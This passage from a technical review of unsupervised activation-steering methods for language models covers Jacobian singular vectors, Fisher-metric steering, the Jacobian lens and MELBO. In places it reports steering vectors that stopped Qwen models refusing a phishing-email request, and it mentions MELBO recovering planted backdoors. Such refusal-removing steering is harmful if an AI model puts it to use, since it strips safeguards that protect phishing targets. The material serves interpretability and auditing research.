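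Other measurements also show a few dominant directions. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found a sharp peak in the top singular values of single-layer Jacobians in Gemma-2-2B, with similar profiles across samples. Wang and colleagues measured effective ranks of about 3 to 6 in Qwen3-8B. But their matrix weights each change by its effect on the next-token probabilities, and they chose contexts in which three tokens held at least 70 per cent of the probability. That choice probably accounts for some of the concentration. They also calculated the ranks from only the 50 leading directions.

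Some of the vectors that changed Qwen's behaviour came from the nearly flat part of the spectrum. More iterations and more padding would reduce the numerical noise in these vectors, but they could still be sensitive to small changes in the prompt, as Wedin's theorem allows. Such a vector may still work when added to the model, but its rank in the list means little.

### What the 15 passes include

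Ayyub and Strand estimate that computing the top k vectors takes roughly 15 forward passes per layer pair. They count five iterations of three passes each, but all three (the two vector-Jacobian products and the second differentiation) are backward passes. Ayyub's loop for a single vector also runs one forward pass per iteration, for a total of 5 forward and 15 backward passes.

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, by the usual rule of thumb. Power iteration avoids some of this computation because it needs no derivatives for the model's weights, but the software still has to store the intermediate values and, in the third step, differentiate through an earlier backward pass.

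The figure of 15 passes also counts a whole block as one vector. Each of the 12 vectors needs its own products, so five iterations take 180 products, even if a GPU computes them in parallel. This total should be compared with the 4,096 backward passes for the full matrix, since a GPU can batch those too. Block iteration therefore needs about 23 times fewer products, whereas comparing 15 passes with 4,096 would give a factor of 270.

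Wang and colleagues used a similar method, randomised decomposition, which replaces repeated multiplication with a larger block. They multiplied 70 random vectors by their matrix once, made the results orthogonal, and multiplied again to form the small matrix for a Rayleigh-Ritz step. This takes 140 products, each requiring two forward passes and one backward pass through part of the model. They report a total of roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents, which seems to leave out the 140 backward passes. Ayyub found that a randomised method converged slightly faster than block iteration, but he kept block iteration because he had already written the code.

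### A shortcut through a random projection

In work that followed his post with Turner, Mack proposed an approximation that needs less compute. He multiplied the target activations by a random matrix W and computed the Jacobian of the result, WJ. Because WJ has 32 rows instead of 4,096, computing it takes 32 backward passes. The leading right singular vectors of WJ estimate those of J. Multiplying J by each estimate, using forward-mode differentiation, and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the matching direction in the target layer.

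It works because each row of WJ is a random mixture of the rows of J. If w is a row of W, then

wᵀJ = Σ σᵢ(w·uᵢ)vᵢᵀ,

so directions with large singular values get more weight. Take the earlier example in which σ₁ is 20 and the other 4,095 singular values are 1. A single row is mostly noise, because the many small terms together outweigh the large one. But all 32 rows contain v₁, while their noise points in different directions. The top right singular vector of WJ then has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with v₁, where 1 would mean the same direction and random vectors would score close to 0.

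The procedure is half an iteration of block power iteration, since it multiplies by Jᵀ once and never by J before choosing the directions. It therefore separates large singular values from small ones less sharply than a full iteration would, and with 32 rows it can return at most 32 directions. Mack used it both on its own and as a starting point for searches that need more compute.

### A map of every layer pair in Qwen3-8B

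Because each pair takes little compute, Ayyub and Strand were able to compute steering vectors for every pair of source and target layers in a model, using a single prompt that asked for help with a phishing email. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, which gives 630 pairs. Finding 12 vectors for each pair took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 23 GPU-seconds per pair.

Block iteration has a smaller advantage over computing exact Jacobians for a complete map than for one pair of layers. A backward pass from a target layer goes through all the earlier layers, so it can yield one row of the Jacobian for every source layer at once. About 143,000 such passes would produce all 630 averaged matrices. Block iteration needs about 113,000 products, though many cross only a few layers.

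Reading the output for more than 7,500 vectors would have been slow, so Ayyub first used the KL divergence to measure how much each one shifted the model's next-token probabilities. He generated text only for pairs in which at least one vector scored above 0.5. The KL divergence was more informative than the singular values, since lower-ranked vectors sometimes shifted the probabilities most.

The filter still let through many uninteresting vectors. Some only changed the formatting or inserted one nonsensical token before the usual answer, and some from very early layers made the text incoherent. The filter could also miss a vector that barely changed the probabilities at first but altered the answer later.

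The length of the steering vectors also distorted parts of the map. Ayyub gave most vectors a length of 10, but MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B have lengths of about 5–15 in early layers and 100–700 in late ones, so the same vector could overwhelm an early layer and hardly affect a late one. For two prompts, Ayyub corrected this by setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream, which gave more coherent text across layers. Source layers in the middle of the model produced the largest shifts most consistently. Layers in the final third had less effect as sources but often worked well as targets.

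Ayyub tried only one sign of each vector. Many of the vectors worked in only one direction, so the map probably misses some behaviours that the opposite sign would have produced. Measuring the KL divergence for both signs would have taken one more forward pass per vector.

The top vector for a given source layer hardly depended on the target layer. The top vectors from layer 14 to layer 19 and from layer 14 to layer 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. This fits the results of Haas and colleagues on random networks. If the pattern holds generally, one or two targets per source would be enough to find the top vector, and most of the 630 calculations would be unnecessary for that purpose.

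Changing the source layer made much more difference. The top vectors from layers 5, 7, 11, 13, 14 and 16 could all stop the model from refusing the phishing request, but the directions that did so differed between source layers. They could still act through the same later computation. Let A be the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 14, and let v be the dominant right singular vector of the Jacobian from layer 14 onwards. The most effective push at layer 7 is then close to the direction of Aᵀv, which can differ greatly from v if the layers in between move content from one direction to another.

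## How a large downstream change is measured and averaged

The singular vectors of J depend on how one measures distance at the target layer. Power iteration multiplies by JᵀJ, which weights changes in every coordinate of that layer equally. With several prompts, the result also depends on whether one averages the changes before measuring them or measures each one separately.

### Replacing JᵀJ by JᵀMJ

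Let the squared size of a change Δ be ΔᵀMΔ, where M is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For a small push θ this is

θᵀJᵀMJθ,

and the most effective unit push is the eigenvector of JᵀMJ with the largest eigenvalue. If M = BᵀB, this eigenvector is the top right singular vector of BJ. Power iteration still works, with one extra multiplication by M between J and Jᵀ. Setting M to the identity gives the ordinary singular vectors.

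Suppose one push moves the target layer by 30 along one coordinate, and a push at right angles to it moves the layer by 6 along another. The first change is larger in Euclidean length. But if the model divides the first coordinate by 30 before using it, the changes become 1 and 6. Measuring length with a matrix M that has 1/900 and 1 on its diagonal accounts for this division, so the second change is larger.

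Ayyub and Strand measure the change by its Euclidean length at the target layer, as does the simplest form of the search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. This measure includes changes that have not yet affected the next word, such as a different plan for the rest of the answer. It also includes changes that later layers shrink or do not use.

### The final gain in Gemma-4-31B

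The Euclidean length of a change at the last layer does not account for how the model turns the stream into token probabilities. After that layer, the model normalises the vector, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and then multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

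The omission mattered in a September 2026 exploration of the base model Gemma-4-31B, written for an application to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The applicant, who described the analysis as perhaps 30 per cent finished, averaged Jacobians to the last layer over many contexts and computed their singular vectors. Measured by Euclidean length, a few directions accounted for nearly all of the variance, but steering along them had little effect on the text.

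The applicant traced this to the final gain, which shrinks some channels (coordinates of the stream) about 30 times more than others. These channels have to change about 30 times as much to have the same effect on the logits, so their changes look huge before the gain and ordinary after it. Leaving out eight channels gave roughly the same result as applying the gain. Other models may have more even gains, which is simple to check before trusting a Euclidean ranking. The same problem could arise at an earlier target layer, because later layers also apply gains before they read the stream. Each of those layers has its own gains, so there is no single correction.

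### Length in logits

The obvious remedy is to measure the change in the logits. If A is the derivative of the logits with respect to the last layer's activations, including the normalisation and the gain, the measure is M = AᵀA. A push along the top eigenvector of JᵀAᵀAJ then produces the largest Euclidean change in the logits.

Measuring a change by its length in logit space has two faults. First, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, adding 1 to each logit is a change of length 447 that has no effect on the probabilities. Second, this measure gives every token the same weight, however unlikely the model is to write it.

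The second fault appeared in Gemma's early layers, where nearly every top direction added a tiny amount to a very large number of tokens, including many that never appeared in the applicant's text sample. These small changes added up to a long vector, even though the model would almost never have written any of those tokens.

### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

A measure based on probabilities avoids both faults. Let p be the next-token probabilities without the push and q the probabilities with it. The KL divergence is

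D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. For a small change Δz in the logits,

D(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ p(y) (Δz(y) − m)²,

where m is the average of Δz weighted by p. The KL divergence is thus about half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own predictions. A uniform shift has no variance, and tokens with tiny probabilities hardly count. For example, if two tokens have a probability of one half each, raising one logit by 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.005. The same rise for a token with a probability of one in a million gives about 0.00000002, although the logit vector changes by the same length in both cases.

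To use this as M, Wang and colleagues write the approximation as a quadratic form in the final activations, measured after normalisation. The matrix is the Fisher information of the softmax,

H = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U,

which is also the covariance of the rows of W_U when one draws tokens from p. With J as the Jacobian from the source layer to those final activations, a push δ changes the predictions by

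D ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure defined at the output back to an earlier layer. If A_ℓ is the Jacobian of the step from layer ℓ to the next, the chain rule gives

G_ℓ = A_ℓᵀ G_ℓ₊₁ A_ℓ.

Measuring the change at any layer in between, using that layer's own G, therefore gives the same answer. The choice of target layer affects the result when the change is measured by Euclidean length, but with the Fisher matrix only the choice of source layer matters.

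However, G can miss a behaviour that a longer push would bring out. Suppose a model refuses a request with near certainty, and the token that would begin a compliant answer has a probability of 0.0001. For a push that raises that token's logit by 1, the Fisher quadratic formula predicts a divergence of only about 0.00005. Raising the logit by 12 would increase the token's probability to about 94 per cent, but the formula predicts a divergence of only 0.007, while the true value is about 2.85. Euclidean length at an earlier layer might have registered the change while the probabilities had barely moved.

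G also covers only the next token, so it can miss a push that changes the answer two sentences later. A researcher could add up the KL divergence over several positions, but only along a text chosen in advance. In his map of layer pairs, Ayyub used KL divergence to filter vectors he had already found by Euclidean length. He measured the actual divergence at the full steering length, so his filter did not have the quadratic formula's error.

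### What the probability-based directions did in Gemma

The applicant also switched to a probability-based measure, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence gave too much weight to a few outliers. For small changes, this square root is proportional to the standard deviation of the logit changes. Averaging it over contexts no longer gives an eigenvector problem, so the applicant had to search for each direction by optimisation. However, searches from three starting points nearly always ended at almost the same vector.

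At layer 30, the strongest direction had British spellings, emotional words and personal accounts at one sign and business language at the other. When the model continued an invented encyclopedia entry about an English village, a push one way added a manor and the family who owned it, while a push the other way added new homes, new businesses and a growing economy. The second direction ran from casual, sometimes childlike language to academic and bureaucratic prose. Pushed towards the casual end, the model continued a tenancy agreement in very simple English, and a stronger push produced a ban on pets "no matter how cute they are".

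The applicant suggested that such directions encode a document's source and type. This makes sense for a base model, since the type of document affects the probability of almost every later word. But the write-up discusses only two directions at one layer, using selected examples and no systematic scoring. The comparison with the earlier directions also doesn't isolate the effect of the measure, because the applicant reports that the averaging changed too: the singular vectors maximised the size of the average downstream change across contexts, while the new directions maximised the average of the sizes measured in each context.

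### FishBack: using the metric to limit side effects

Wang and colleagues use G for nearly the opposite purpose to unsupervised steering. Their method, FishBack, starts from a known concept, such as the change from "run" to "runs", and looks for a push that produces the change while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. A probe β, built from the average difference between such word pairs, measures the concept at the final layer. At the source layer it becomes q = Jᵀβ, the direction in which the concept score rises fastest. To raise the score by ρ at the smallest cost ½δᵀGδ, the best push is

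δ = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q),

where G† is the pseudoinverse of G.

Suppose G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, q is (1, 1) and ρ is 1. A push straight along q is (0.5, 0.5), with a penalty of about 12.6. The formula gives a push of roughly (0.01, 0.99), which raises the concept score by the same amount with a penalty of about 0.5. FishBack therefore tends to avoid the directions with the largest eigenvalues of G, which an unsupervised search would return first.

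Those eigenvalues were very uneven. In GPT-2 Small, the median effective rank fell from 131 at layer 11 to 18 at layer 3, out of 768 dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, again counting only the 50 leading directions, it was between 4 and 6 at the three layers tested, about as low as in Qwen3-8B. Part of this concentration comes from H. If only three tokens had nonzero probability, H would have a rank of at most 2, and so would G, however many directions the layers in between passed on. A low effective rank for G is therefore weaker evidence that the layers pass on few directions than a low effective rank for J.

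The steering tests changed verbs to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense. They compared methods only in cases where both reached the same probability for the new form, and measured side effects as the KL divergence over all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's side effects to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean FishBack's were smaller. For the two larger models, the figures cover only the early and middle layers.

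| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

CAA still had smaller side effects in about three cases in ten on every model. At the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models, FishBack had no significant advantage over the version without G. The eigenvalues of G were more even there, so there was less to gain from using G.

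The test also suits FishBack, because the side effects it counts are very close to the quantity that G approximates. Changing a verb ending affects the next token directly, unlike changing whether a model refuses or resists correction. The version that replaces G with the identity measures the length of the push at the *source* layer, ignoring what later layers do to it. The experiment therefore supports taking later layers into account, but does not compare the Fisher matrix with Euclidean length at the target.

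At least in simple models, FishBack's direction can remain good even when steps are so large that the quadratic formula's predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested it in small synthetic models where they could compute the best push exactly, and its cosine similarity with that push was at least 0.997. The typical steps in that test were between 82 and 1,183 times as long as the limit within which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy.

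### Averaging or stacking prompts

Each prompt has its own Jacobian. With n prompts, one option is to average the matrices into

J̄ = (1/n)(J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)

and take the singular vectors of J̄. The other is to stack the matrices on top of one another in one tall matrix. The squared length of its response to v is the sum of the squared lengths ‖Jₚv‖², so its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

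J₁ᵀJ₁ + J₂ᵀJ₂ + … + JₙᵀJₙ.

Take two prompts with Jacobians uvᵀ and −uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. A push along v moves the target along u on one prompt and the opposite way on the other. The average Jacobian is zero, so v appears to have no effect. The stacked version gives 2vvᵀ, with v as its top direction. More generally,

(1/n) Σ ‖Jₚv‖² = ‖J̄v‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖Jₚv − J̄v‖².

Stacking therefore counts both the part of the response that is consistent across prompts and the part that varies, whereas averaging counts only the consistent part. If a push moved the target by the same distance on each of 32 prompts, but in 32 mutually perpendicular directions, the average response would be only 18 per cent as long as each individual response.

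Averaging favours directions with consistent effects across prompts, which is useful for a steering vector that should do the same thing everywhere, but it can also discard meaningful directions. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones could have opposite effects at the target layer on the two kinds of prompt, and these would cancel in a balanced average. Stacking would keep this direction, but it lets a single unusual prompt dominate more easily. If one prompt out of 32 produces a response ten times as strong as each of the others, it supplies 76 per cent of the sum of squares, compared with 24 per cent of an average in which all the responses point the same way.

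The same choice arises for the token positions within a prompt. The code in *Power Steering*, an online account of Ayyub and Strand's method, stacks the target activations from different positions. For several prompts, Ayyub took the singular vectors of the sum of the Jacobians, which are the same as those of the average. Stacked Jacobians from prompts of different lengths have different numbers of rows and cannot be added, so this version presumably combines the positions in some other way first. On Qwen3-14B, averaging over 32 prompts about corrigibility and self-preservation gave vectors that performed about as well as those from a single prompt and carried over between the two topics no better.

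Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, averages the downstream change over both positions and prompts. Its linear version uses J̄ because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. In an earlier online discussion, Mack hoped that an objective defined over several prompts, which had worked well in diffusion models, would also work in language models, and guessed that combining it with his own objective would give the best results. FishBack computes a separate G for each context instead of averaging over positions or prompts.

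One of the diffusion papers averages singular vectors found on separate prompts instead of averaging the Jacobians. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so vectors from two prompts can cancel unless one first matches their signs. Averaging the Jacobians avoids this problem because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix uvᵀ unchanged.

### The Jacobian lens

The most extensive use of averaged Jacobians so far comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find out which words an activation in the middle of a model disposes it to say, now or later. A Jacobian from a single prompt, they argue, mixes this general disposition with the particular use the model is making of a concept in that context. They therefore average:

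J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t).

The average runs over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

The product W_U J̄_ℓ, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "Mars" is the direction in which a small push raises the logit of "Mars" fastest, averaged over contexts and later positions. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. To read an activation, they multiply it by J̄_ℓ, apply the final normalisation and W_U, and list the tokens with the highest scores. They do not rank the directions by singular value. Each direction corresponds to a token, however weak its effect, and directions for related tokens need not be at right angles.

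To test whether the average contains useful information, they used prompts that a model can answer only by working out an unstated intermediate concept. On a question whose answer was "red", the lens showed "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of such prompts, the lens showed the intermediate concept more reliably than the logit lens, an older technique that applies W_U directly, which is equivalent to setting J̄_ℓ to the identity. Averaging over ten text samples was enough to beat the logit lens, and using up to 1,000 helped modestly more. Some individual Jacobians were far larger than the rest, but using the median of each entry instead of the mean made little difference.

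The directions also worked for finite interventions. The model answered "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and then name it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal component along "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the chosen word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. An averaged first derivative can therefore predict the effect of a much larger change, at least for naming a word.

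They then split each whole-concept vector, built from differences between activations, into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the chosen word in the top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder scaled to the same size. Some of this gap is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words and the test measures whether a word ranks highly. The result still confirms that a small part of an activation can have most of the effect on a given output.

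The lens fails in roughly the first third of the model, where its readings are mostly noise and its directions occupy only a small part of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers lack content for the lens to read or the averaged Jacobian fails to show it. The applicant who ran the Gemma project suspected a fault in the measure. Gemma's early layers had looked alike mainly because of logit changes spread over tokens the model almost never writes. The applicant expected the same of Anthropic's models but could not check.

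Single-prompt Jacobians do give usable directions at these depths, such as Ayyub's anti-refusal vectors from layers 5, 7 and 11 of Qwen3-8B. Early layers may respond so differently across contexts that averaging removes the directions that matter on a particular prompt. But the two projects used different models and target layers, and neither compared single-prompt and averaged Jacobians at the same early layer.

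## Searching with steps of finite size

The Jacobian describes the effects of perturbations that are far too small to steer with. Ayyub ranked directions by their effect near zero and then added vectors of length 10, where the ranking may differ. MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in April 2024, avoids this problem by measuring the downstream change at a chosen length R.

### The objective and its exponents

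Let Δₙᵢ(θ) be the downstream change at token position i of prompt n. The search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* tries to

maximise Σₙ (Σᵢ ‖Δₙᵢ(θ)‖ᵖ)^(1/q) over all θ with ‖θ‖ = R.

The constraint on length is necessary because the search could otherwise increase the change simply by making the vector longer.

The exponent p determines how much the objective favours changes concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose one push moves ten tokens by 1 each, and another moves a single token by 3. The first push scores higher with p = 2 (10 against 9), but the second scores higher with p = 4 (81 against 10). Mack and Turner recommend p = 2 as the default and p = 4 for more concentrated effects. Values above 4 tended to give vectors that either did nothing or produced gibberish.

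With one prompt, q doesn't affect which vector is best, but it does affect how easily the search starts. A random vector typically changes the target layer very little. If p = 4 and q = 1, a change of 0.1 at one position adds only 0.0001 to the objective, which is then almost flat. Setting q equal to p raises the value to 0.1 and makes the gradient steeper. The recommended values for q are therefore 1 and p.

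By default, the source is layer 8 and the target is eight layers before the end. Ayyub followed this rule of thumb when he ran MELBO from layer 7 to layer 32 of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. The objective normally covers all token positions, though Mack and Turner sometimes used only the last few, just before a chat model's reply.

### Training the vectors

The search starts from a random vector of length R. Each step runs the model with this vector added at every token position and computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the vector. It then removes the part of the gradient that points along the vector, moves the vector along what remains, and rescales it to length R. Mack and Turner set the step sizes with AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser that does not let step sizes recover after large gradients have reduced them. Adam itself sometimes oscillated without converging, and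 plain gradient ascent with momentum converged noisily.

All this takes much more compute than power iteration. Ayyub and Strand say their method needs a fraction of the compute MELBO uses for each pair of layers. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best vector, because the objective can have many local maxima and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Mack and Turner hoped to benefit from this, since different maxima might correspond to different behaviours. They trained vectors one at a time from new random starts, often requiring each to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. They found that this constraint helped produce a variety of behaviours, especially from larger models.

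Orthogonal pushes can still have similar effects because the constraint applies only at the source layer. Two of the 32 vectors that Mack and Turner trained on Qwen-14B-Chat stopped the model from refusing a request. Mack later compared the changes these two vectors caused at the target layer and found a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all positions and 0.87 at the marker that opens the model's reply. The average over all pairs of the 32 vectors was 0.25, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity close to 0. He suggested penalising similarity between the downstream changes instead of forcing the pushes to be orthogonal.

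The same objective can also train a more flexible intervention, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for the output weights of the source layer's MLP:

W_out′ = W_out + R·BAᵀ.

A and B are narrow matrices whose columns have length 1. If each has a single column, a and b, the adapter adds R(a·z)b to the stream, where z is the vector of the MLP's hidden activations. The size of the added vector then depends on the token, and with more columns its direction does too. Mack and Turner had the impression that these adapters behaved less consistently across prompts than steering vectors did, and they attributed this to the adapters' extra freedom.

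### What happens as R shrinks

For very small R, the search and the Jacobian give the same answer. Take p = 2 and q = 1, so that the objective is

F(θ) = ‖Δ(θ)‖²,

where Δ(θ) stacks the changes from all positions and prompts. Write J(θ) for the Jacobian of Δ at θ. The gradient of F is 2J(θ)ᵀΔ(θ), which is zero at θ = 0 because Δ(0) = 0. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

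2J(θ)ᵀJ(θ) + 2 Σₐ Δₐ(θ)Hₐ(θ).

Here Δₐ is coordinate a of the downstream change and Hₐ is its own matrix of second derivatives. The sum also vanishes at θ = 0, which leaves 2JᵀJ. For a unit vector v, the Taylor expansion is therefore

F(Rv) = R²‖Jv‖² + terms of order R³ and higher.

As R shrinks, the first term dominates. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, the unit vector that maximises this term is v₁, the top right singular vector. Requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones then gives v₂, v₃ and so on. With several prompts, these are the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobian, not the average one. With p = 4, the search in this limit instead maximises the sum of ‖Jᵢv‖⁴ over positions, which is not a singular-vector problem.

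The approximation fails first where singular values are close together. The scores of the top two directions differ by R²(σ₁² − σ₂²), and higher-order terms only have to exceed this difference to change which direction is better. The R³ term also changes sign when v does, so v and −v usually have different scores at a finite length. MELBO can use this difference to choose between them, which is impossible using J alone.

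### A neuron that is closed at zero

A stream with two coordinates is enough to show how far the two methods can disagree. Let a ReLU neuron read coordinate 2, open when that coordinate exceeds 1, and write to coordinate 1:

f(x) = x + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)·e₁,

where e₁ is the unit vector along the first axis. At x = 0 the neuron is closed, so J is the identity matrix and all directions tie. The tie is exact for every R up to 1, since no push of that length can open the neuron.

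At R = 2, a push along the first axis still arrives with a length of 2, but a push of (0, 2) turns the neuron on and arrives as (2, 2), with a length of 2.83. The best push is about 70 degrees from the first axis, at roughly (0.68, 1.88), and arrives as (2.44, 1.88), with a length of 3.08. For very large R, the threshold hardly matters, and the ratio of the change to the push approaches 2.41, the top singular value in the earlier example where the same neuron was on.

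The example also shows why the search needs restarts. At R = 2, the neuron opens only for pushes between 30 and 150 degrees from the first axis. Everywhere else on the circle, the change has a length of exactly 2, so the gradient along the circle is zero and a search that starts there never moves. A search that starts between about 134 and 150 degrees moves back to the edge of this flat region, because the neuron's output initially cancels part of the push. Only about 29 per cent of random starts reach the best direction.

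In thousands of dimensions, a random start has only a small component along any one neuron's reading direction, so a firmly closed neuron would nearly always stay closed. MELBO may therefore still miss some of what the Jacobian misses, even though it searches at a finite length. The finite length is more likely to help when a neuron is near its threshold, when a smooth activation function leaves some gradient on the closed side, or when a neuron opens as the search moves for some other reason.

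### Why large effects are rare

On most of Mack's examples, the trained vectors led to varied and fluent text over an intermediate range of R. Random vectors seemed to have no such range. Before trying the method, Mack had thought it might fail at every length, with short vectors doing nothing and long ones producing gibberish.

He attributes this to noise stability, the tendency of deep networks to damp random disturbances, which Arora and colleagues had measured in image classifiers in 2018. One possible reason for it is that a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions. The directions for those features then cannot all be orthogonal, so each feature interferes slightly when the model reads another. Nonlinear gates can remove this interference by suppressing small inputs. A random push gives each reading direction only a small input, so the same gates would remove much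 of its effect too.

This reasoning is the basis for what Mack calls the high-impact principle, that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length is probably one that later computations use. It is also why he prefers small values of R. If compute were no concern, he would search many times at a small R instead of once at a large one, because longer vectors produce behaviours that are more varied but less meaningful.

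In a 2024 interim report on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel moved the model's activations gradually away from their normal values and measured how much the output changed. They found plateaus, where the output hardly changed until the activations had moved a certain distance, and then changed quickly. Activations left the plateau sooner when moved towards activations from other real text than when moved in random directions. This supports the idea that models respond more to directions that carry information. It also suggests a reason to search with steps of finite size, since a derivative measured in the middle of a plateau may indicate little about which direction leaves it soonest.

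Later work showed how much such comparisons depend on the choice of random directions. Gurnee had reported in 2024 that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders changed GPT-2's predictions far more than random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), replaced the uniformly random directions with ones that matched the covariance of real activations. Against this baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Mack's comparison used ordinary random vectors. Random vectors with the covariance of real activations would be a harder test for MELBO, and would show whether the search finds more than the directions in which activations already vary most.

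### Whether a sensitive direction is one the model uses

MELBO picks the best vector it can find, so a comparison with random vectors has to account for that selection. Even a network with random weights can be more sensitive in some directions than in others, and the search would then favor the most sensitive ones. The untrained networks that Haas and colleagues studied also had a few dominant singular values. Running MELBO on an untrained copy of the same model would help separate the effect of training from the effect of depth.

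A related concern came up in the discussion of *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Researchers can optimise an input to make even a randomly initialised network output a particular fact, so getting that output does not prove that the network knew the fact. MELBO's objective, however, does not specify any behaviour, so the search cannot build a chosen answer into the vector. A coherent answer is a side effect of maximising distance. MELBO also recovered planted backdoors, which is further evidence that at least some of the behaviours were already in the model.

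The vectors may still work by putting the stream into states that no text would produce. Goodfire's *manifold steering* gives an example from a Llama model, where the activations for the seven days of the week form clusters around a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday takes the activations through the inside of the circle, where none of the days lie. The model's behavior there may reveal little about how it normally handles days.

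Readers of the MELBO post suggested limiting the search to plausible activations, for example by measuring the length of a push in standard deviations of ordinary activations. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1, a push of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first and ten standard deviations along the second. This limit would make the vectors better evidence of how a model normally works, but the direction behind a dormant backdoor might look implausible too, so the search could miss what an auditor is looking for.

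Ayyub tested how strongly some of his Jacobian-based vectors were present in Qwen3-1.7B-Base without steering. At the last token of each prompt, he measured the component of the source layer's MLP output along a steering vector and divided it by the typical component along a random direction. One vector that brought out step-by-step arithmetic scored 3.7 on arithmetic prompts and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics, so the unsteered model already used that direction selectively. The top singular vector for the same two layers, which is the direction to which the target layer was most sensitive, scored only 0.34 on the arithmetic prompts. It was less present than a random direction, even though he had computed it for prompts of that kind.

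A large effect also doesn't show that a direction is the only one behind a behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that orthogonal perturbations steered several models nearly as well as the original vectors. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), building on MELBO, gave a more extreme example in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. They used vectors with a length of about 20 in a small Qwen model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions.

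The vectors' shared effect can't come simply from all of them containing the same "write code" direction w. The squared cosines between w and 800 mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so a typical vector of length 20 can have a component of at most 20/√800, or about 0.7, along w. A random vector of the same length would typically have a component of about 0.4. The difference is too small to explain why the trained vectors make the model write code and random ones do not. Later layers must therefore turn many different added vectors into similar states. Each of the 800 vectors has a large effect, but at most a few of them can lie close to a direction the model uses to represent a request for code.

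### Choosing R

R affects both which vector the search finds and what that vector does when added to the model. Mack and Turner set R by hand, trying different values until the text was varied but still fluent. Mack later guessed that plotting the variety of the completions against R could automate this choice. He expected variety to stay near zero, rise sharply at some threshold, and remain high as the text became incoherent, so the best R would be at the threshold.

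*ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), a project from a training course in AI safety, tested this idea on Llama-3.2-1B. It measured variety with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of each completion as a vector, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the text made sense. A value of about 0.75, close to the peak in variety, gave the most interesting vectors as judged by eye. Beyond the peak, variety fell because the model began to repeat itself and repetitive texts had similar embeddings. The peak is a convenient guide for this model, but a model that produced many different kinds of gibberish when it broke down might not have one.

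In his later work on deep causal transcoders, Mack calibrated R without generating any text. He draws random unit vectors v and compares the actual change Δ(Rv) with the linear prediction RJv. He increases R until the nonlinear part, the difference between the two, is half as large as the linear part. In the closed-neuron example, comparing root mean squares over all directions, R comes to about 2.4, well past the threshold of 1. Mack reports that the ratio of 0.5 worked across various models when source and target were ten layers apart, though he calls the procedure preliminary.

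The procedure assumes that nonlinear effects begin at roughly the same length in all important directions. The plateaus Heimersheim and Mendel found give some reason to doubt this, since random pushes had to be longer than the others to have an effect. At the length where random vectors reach a ratio of 0.5, a push in a sensitive direction may already be well into the nonlinear range, or so long that the text no longer makes sense.

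Ayyub's rule sets the length of the push to 0.35 times that of the residual stream. It is simpler and addresses a different problem. Each layer normalises the stream before using it, so much of a push's effect comes from how far it rotates the stream. A perpendicular push of this length rotates the stream by about 19 degrees and lengthens it by 6 per cent. A perpendicular push with a fixed length of 10 would rotate a stream of length 20 by 27 degrees, but one of length 500 by only about 1 degree. This variation may be why a fixed length distorted Ayyub's map of layer pairs.

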